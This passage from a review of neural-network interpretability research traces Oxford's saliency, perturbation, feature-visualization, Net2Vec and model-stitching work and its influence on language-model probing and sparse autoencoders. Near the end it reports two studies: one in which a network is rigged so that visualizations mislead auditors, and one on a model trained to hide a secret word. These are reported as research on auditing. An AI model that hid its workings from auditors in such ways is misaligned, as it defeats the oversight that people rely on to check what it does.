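The extremal masks came first in only one of the four comparisons, so their main advantage over the best rivals was their clearer meaning. Fong and colleagues also found that, for 98.45% of ImageNet's validation images, showing the network more of the image consistently raised its score until the visible area reached the size of the extremal mask.

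The same search works inside a network. Fong and colleagues switched off whole channels (the grids of activations that individual filters produce) instead of blurring pixels. For one image, 25 of a layer's 528 channels were enough to keep the original score. A list of channels is hard to interpret, so they used inversion to picture what the remaining channels encoded. They released their code as TorchRay, a library that also contains other attribution methods and the benchmarks, which makes it easier to compare methods fairly.

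### Do the maps depend on the network at all?

The most influential test of saliency maps came from outside Oxford. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map which explains a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they compared the maps of a normally trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised them.

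Gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. So did maps from Grad-CAM, a popular method that weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient and adds the channels up. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the weights became random. Many still looked convincing because they traced the object's edges, and Adebayo and colleagues got very similar pictures from an ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained network. This fits with Mahendran and Vedaldi's finding two years earlier that changing the unit made little difference to the same kind of picture.

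Some results depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. When they multiplied the gradient by the image, a bird remained visible after they had randomized several blocks of layers, because its outline came from the image itself. But the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely.

Fong and colleagues ran the weight test on extremal perturbations in 2019, and the masks clearly changed. They showed this only with example pictures, which are weaker evidence than a measured score.

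*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of these checks depends on the task. Even guided backpropagation passed on specially built images containing several objects. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that maps made of random noise score very well, because noise always changes. A method can therefore pass the checks without explaining anything. A failure is more informative, but it applies only to the task and network tested.

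### The group's own review

In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) measured how much a map depends on the category it is meant to explain. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they made one map for the category the network ranked most likely and another for the category it ranked least likely, such as a spider in a picture of a dog. The two maps should have little in common. For guided backpropagation and the basic version of excitation backprop, the correlation between them was close to 1 at every layer, so the maps were almost the same. The contrastive version of excitation backprop had the correlation closest to zero.

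They also explained why Grad-CAM works only at the last convolutional layer. The method averages the gradient over the whole image, so every position gets the same channel weights, and the map can distinguish the cat from the dog only through differences in the channels' own activations. Channels in late layers often respond to only one of the animals, but those in earlier layers tend to respond to both. On VOC, Grad-CAM maps from most earlier layers did worse than pointing at the centre of the image.

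Rebuffi and colleagues showed that several methods share two steps. The first finds how much each position in the image contributes to the gradient of a layer's weights, and the second reduces that contribution to a single number. Their new method, NormGrad, uses the overall size of the contribution, while an older method adds up each channel's gradient multiplied by its activation. The older method scored higher on VOC with ResNet-50, reaching 91.2% with maps combined from several layers, compared with 84.6% for NormGrad's best layer.

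### How far researchers trust the maps now

Recent evaluations often use a deletion test related to Fong and Vedaldi's game. The researcher removes pixels in the order a map ranks them and records how fast the network's confidence falls, then repeats this in random order. But removing pixels creates images unlike any in the training data, and the network may respond to that difference instead of the missing evidence.

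Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters for a network that classifies breast MRI scans. When they painted regions black in a random order, the score was 0.355 (lower is better). Following the order given by each method's map produced scores between 0.346 and 0.358, so the maps seemed almost worthless. They then made the network skip the regions instead, which is possible with a transformer because it processes an image as separate patches. The random order now scored 0.512, and the two best methods, one of them Grad-CAM, scored 0.336. The maps did contain information that the usual test had hidden. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to more accurate classifiers.

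Other tests have similar problems. According to *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), common perturbation measures often fail to separate real maps from random ones. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) cites evidence that methods that do well when pixels are deleted can do badly when pixels are gradually restored. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) avoided some of the uncertainty by using simple logic problems, where they knew which inputs mattered. Every method they analysed missed necessary information in some scenarios.

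The results are better when the evidence is in one part of the image. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (2026) reports that deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order, with a blurred image as the background, lowered a network's confidence about 2.6 times as fast as deleting them at random. The maps also collapsed when the researchers randomized the later layers. They showed that the network was using the hand, but were too coarse to separate the fingers. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for heatmaps on detectors of AI-generated pictures. The signs of a generated image are spread through its texture, so there may be no compact region to find.

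Even an accurate map may not help its reader. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that attribution maps were good enough for spotting biases in simple cases but did little to help real users understand a network in complicated ones. One explanation he explores is that a map shows where the important evidence is but not what the network detects there. With the chocolate sauce, the location was enough because anyone can recognise a spoon. But if a map highlights a dog's whole face, the reader can't tell whether the network is responding to the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or something else.

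## What did later interpretability research take from this work, and how has it held up?

Synthesized images can suggest what a network detects, which attribution maps do not establish. The Oxford group's influence is also easiest to document in image synthesis.

### From inversion to DeepDream and circuits

In June 2015, seven months after Mahendran and Vedaldi released their first inversion paper, three Google engineers made synthesized images famous with *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). They used activation maximization to turn random noise into pictures of bananas and other objects. Like Mahendran and Vedaldi, they needed a natural image prior to make this work well, and theirs required neighbouring pixels to be correlated. They also exaggerated resemblances in ordinary photographs. If a cloud looked a little like a bird, repeated changes made it more birdlike until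 a detailed bird appeared. Google released the code as DeepDream.

The pictures could also reveal mistakes in what a network had learned. One network's pictures of dumbbells always included a muscular arm, perhaps because none of its training images showed a dumbbell without someone holding it.

In their 2016 article, Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote that Google's work built on their idea of natural pre-images. This is their own account, and the similarity alone doesn't prove it, because smoothness penalties were already common in image processing. Google's work clearly influenced theirs, because they credited Google with the random shifts (jitter) they added to their method.

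Better evidence of Oxford's influence comes from *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), a survey by two of the three Google engineers and a colleague. It credited Mahendran and Vedaldi with introducing the smoothness penalty to this kind of work, cited inversion as a way to learn what a model keeps and discards, and thanked Vedaldi and Fong for their comments. Google's announcement, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), described the article as building on DeepDream, Google's own earlier work, and on a lot of later work by others. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) released Lucid, a software library for making these images, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, and described the library as building on DeepDream too.

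By then the Oxford penalty was no longer the preferred tool, partly because it blurs real edges. Olah and colleagues kept the idea of favouring natural-looking images but replaced the formula. At each of 2,560 steps, they shifted the image slightly, rotated it and rescaled it. They also described the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and rescaled the waves so that fine detail no longer dominated the search. Rescaling the waves changes the path the search takes but not which image would score highest.

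They also found that a single picture could mislead. One unit's picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they generated a deliberately varied set of pictures for that unit, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. Unit 55 in a later layer responded to cats, foxes and cars. Mahendran and Vedaldi had already found that most single units had no obvious meaning, and this unit showed that some have several unrelated meanings.

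In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues used such pictures to label the units of the same Google network, then studied the weights between them. They called a group of connected units a circuit. In one circuit, a car detector received positive weights from a window detector in the upper part of its field of view and from a wheel detector in the lower part. They also discussed unit 55 as an example of a "polysemantic" neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things.

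In the circuits work's most careful example, a family of units that detect curves, the researchers used photographs and artificial curves as well as synthesized images. They also read the weights, and set weights by hand to reproduce the behaviour. The work took its pictures from *Feature Visualization*, so Oxford's influence on it was mostly indirect.

### Do synthesized images help people?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested the 2017 images on people. Participants saw either synthesized images or dataset photographs that strongly activated one of a network's feature maps. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with synthesized images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing.

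This comparison may favour photographs, since the test images were photographs too. The main argument for synthesis, made by Olah and colleagues, was also a different one, that synthesis separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely tends to appear with the cause. For instance, the photographs that most activate a dumbbell detector might all include an arm, even if the unit would respond without one.

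In *How Well Do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether visualizations help people judge what causes a unit's activation to change. Participants saw a photograph with a square covering one of two places and judged which placement changed the activation more. They scored about 60% with no examples, 68% with synthesized images and 66 to 67% with other kinds of example, including photographs. Synthesized images had no substantial advantage over the other examples, although this was the task where they should have helped most.

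In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that the images can also be misleading. They modified a network by adding units that treated photographs and synthesized images differently. The network behaved normally on photographs, but anyone who tried to visualize a unit got an unrelated picture chosen in advance. A developer could use this trick to keep an auditor from learning what a network does.

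Such a trick requires control over the network and isn't present in ordinary ones, but the researchers also found that an unmodified network processed synthesized images differently from photographs through much of its depth. This affects honest users too, because it weakens the assumption that a unit's response to a synthesized image explains its response to a photograph. A stronger defense of the method is that careful users never relied on the pictures alone. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualization would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself, and the curve detector study used several other kinds of evidence.

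### Concepts spread over many units

If single units often have no clear meaning, researchers can study combinations of units instead. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) asked how many of a layer's filters it takes to represent a concept such as "dog". They pointed out that a layer usually has far fewer filters than a complex scene has concepts, so at least some concepts must share filters.

They used Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 images with labels for about 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and their parts. For 682 of the concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels. They ran the images through AlexNet and recorded where each filter was strongly active, meaning in the top 0.5% of its activations. Then they learned a weight for each filter and predicted the concept wherever the weighted sum was positive:

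w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ > 0

Here s is 1 where a filter is strongly active and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the weights for "dog" were 1 for a fur filter, 2 for an ear filter and −3 for a wheel filter. A place with fur and ears would score 3 and count as dog, while a place with fur and a wheel would score −2 and not count. The network's own weights stay fixed.

They compared each combination with the single filter that best matched the concept, using images held back from training. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well. Segmentation means marking the concept's pixels, and classification means saying whether it appears anywhere in the image. (For classification, they used each filter's average activation.)

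| AlexNet layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1st convolutional | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2nd | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3rd | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4th | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5th | 75.7% | 88.1% |

A combination can always copy the best single filter by giving every other filter a weight of zero, so the fair test is whether it wins on the held-out images. Most of the failures involved concepts with fewer than 100 training examples or, for segmentation, objects that filled less than 1% of the image, which suggests that the training was at fault.

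Combining filters raised average segmentation scores to between two and four times those of the best single filters in networks trained with labels, and to five or six times in networks trained without them. In the last convolutional layer, segmentation was best with only some of the filters, about 8 for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

Single filters also responded to several concepts, such as one in the last convolutional layer that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Fong and Vedaldi argued that researchers miss such complications when they look only at the images that activate a filter most, so they showed examples from across the range of scores. The combinations of filters marked dogs and aeroplanes sensibly in most of these examples, while the single filters produced readable results only near the top of the range.

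The weights for a concept form a vector, so one can compare concepts by the angle between their vectors. The nearest concept to "dog" was "cat" for segmentation and "muzzle" for classification. The closest match to "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was "sky", but the similarity was only 0.17, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. This is weak evidence that the concepts are neatly organized.

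The study shows that a simple weighted sum can extract these concepts from a layer. Fong and Vedaldi didn't test whether changing the combinations changed the network's output, so the network itself may not extract the concepts this way.

CORDIS lists *Net2Vec* under IDIU, although the paper's acknowledgement gives a different grant number, 677195. Other researchers still use the method. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses two versions of it as baselines, one with all the filters and one with 16.

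### Concept directions in language models

Researchers now do something similar with language models. They collect a layer's activations for texts with and without some property, such as harmful intent, and train a linear classifier, or probe, to tell them apart. The classifier's weights define a direction that represents the property. This method closely resembles *Net2Vec* but didn't necessarily come from it. Fong and Vedaldi cited Alain and Bengio's 2016 work on linear probes, and Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues published a similar method, concept activation vectors, in late 2017, shortly before *Net2Vec* appeared.

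Sparse autoencoders remove the need to choose the concepts in advance. They approximate a layer's activations, x, as a sum of learned directions d, each multiplied by a strength f that is zero or positive. Training minimizes

‖x − (b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where b is a constant. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the strengths at zero, so that only a few directions describe any one piece of text. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a direction and try to name it. With *Net2Vec*, by contrast, a person supplies the name and the labelled examples first.

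Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted up to 34 million such features from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they strengthened one that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Interventions like this provide the causal evidence that *Net2Vec* lacked. Olah is an author of this paper and of *Inceptionism* and *Feature Visualization*, which links it to the work on synthesized images but not to *Net2Vec*.

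The older approach of learning a weighted combination directly still works well when a researcher already knows the concept and has labelled examples. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent better than probes built on features from the newer sparse autoencoders.

In vision, Fel connected the two approaches by showing that existing methods of extracting concepts can all be treated as dictionary learning, the general problem sparse autoencoders also address. He then synthesized images for the extracted concepts instead of for single units.

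### Joining two networks

Two networks trained separately can do the same job with entirely different numbers inside. To test whether such networks had nevertheless learned the same thing, Lenc and Vedaldi cut both at some layer and joined the first part of one to the last part of the other.

Joining the two networks directly would fail even if they were nearly identical, because one might produce (edge, colour) = (3, 1) where the other takes (colour, edge) = (1, 3). So Lenc and Vedaldi put a small layer at the join, which computes weighted sums of the incoming channels at each position, and trained only that layer. If the combined network classifies images about as well as the original, the first network's code contains the information the second uses, in a form that a simple map can translate.

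They found that early layers were largely interchangeable, even between a network trained to recognise objects and one trained to recognise scenes. Accuracy fell more when they joined the networks at deeper layers, where the networks had specialised. This supports the idea that networks learn similar basic features whatever their task.

Model stitching predates IDIU, which supported only the longer journal version of Lenc and Vedaldi's study. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak credited the two with the method and extended it. They joined networks of the same design, some trained with labels and some without, and accuracy barely fell. They also found that the early layers of a network trained on more data could improve a weaker network.

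More recent work has made the results harder to interpret. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully joined networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data, and could even feed clustered random noise into the later layers of an image classifier. The extra layer only has to produce inputs that lead to the right answers, and it can do that if the incoming codes separate the categories, whatever the codes represent. A successful join therefore doesn't prove that two networks represent the same things, though a failed one is still informative if the extra layer's training worked.

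### Use in AI governance

The Oxford papers also reached a policy audience. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed ways for AI developers to support their claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy with evidence outsiders can check. Interpretability was one of their ten recommendations, alongside measures such as outside audits and rewards for finding bias. They expected interpretability to become a key part of audits wherever AI could harm people's rights or welfare.

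They cited six papers that Vedaldi co-wrote:

| Paper | What they cited it for | On IDIU's list? |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* | Heatmaps, and the role of a network's internal parts | No |
| *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* | Heatmaps | Yes |
| *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* | Heatmaps | No |
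| *Salient Deconvolutional Networks* | Whether explanations are reliable, and the role of internal parts | Yes |
| *Deep Image Prior* | The role of internal parts | Yes |
| Lenc and Vedaldi's equivalence study | The role of internal parts | Only the later journal version |

Most of these citations appear several to a sentence in an appendix that surveys the field, and none of the recommendations depends on any one of the papers. Brundage and colleagues described attribution for image models as one of the best-developed areas of interpretability, and suggested that funders support neglected areas, such as agreeing on what counts as a good explanation and building models that are interpretable from the start. They also warned that misleading explanations could create unjustified trust.

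Ruth Fong, who co-wrote two of the six papers, was also one of the report's 59 listed authors, so the citations are not entirely independent evidence of the group's reach. She was listed tenth, and the names after the first five appear roughly in order of contribution. She probably worked on the interpretability section, since experts drafted the parts on subjects they knew, but the report doesn't identify who wrote it.

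### Reading the activations of language models

Researchers have returned to inversion, in a different form, with language models. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same internal code in standard text-generating transformers. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no matches.

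They also recovered prompts exactly. In these models, the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point, so the algorithm can try possible first tokens (words or parts of words) until one reproduces the recorded activations, keep it, and go on to the second. The algorithm doesn't need a natural image prior, because the list of tokens is finite and only one fits.

In 2014, Mahendran and Vedaldi asked which different images a network treats as nearly the same, and therefore what information it discards. Recovering a prompt exactly can't answer that question, because two prompts may have activations that differ only in the tenth decimal place. A difference that small is enough to tell the prompts apart but may not affect what the model does next. Exact recovery matters more for privacy, since anyone who stores a model's activations may in effect be storing the user's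 text.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to recover what a model's activations mean, rather than the input that produced them. They trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. It could reveal information that was not in the prompt, such as a secret word the other model had been trained to hide. On all four tasks they tested, their best versions matched or beat earlier methods that use a model's internals.

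This goes beyond inversion because the answer may reflect the model's knowledge or intentions, not just its input. The problem with priors also returns, because a language model can write a plausible answer whether or not the activations support it. Karvonen and colleagues could check the secret word because they already knew it, but an auditor looking for an unknown word would need another way to confirm the answer.
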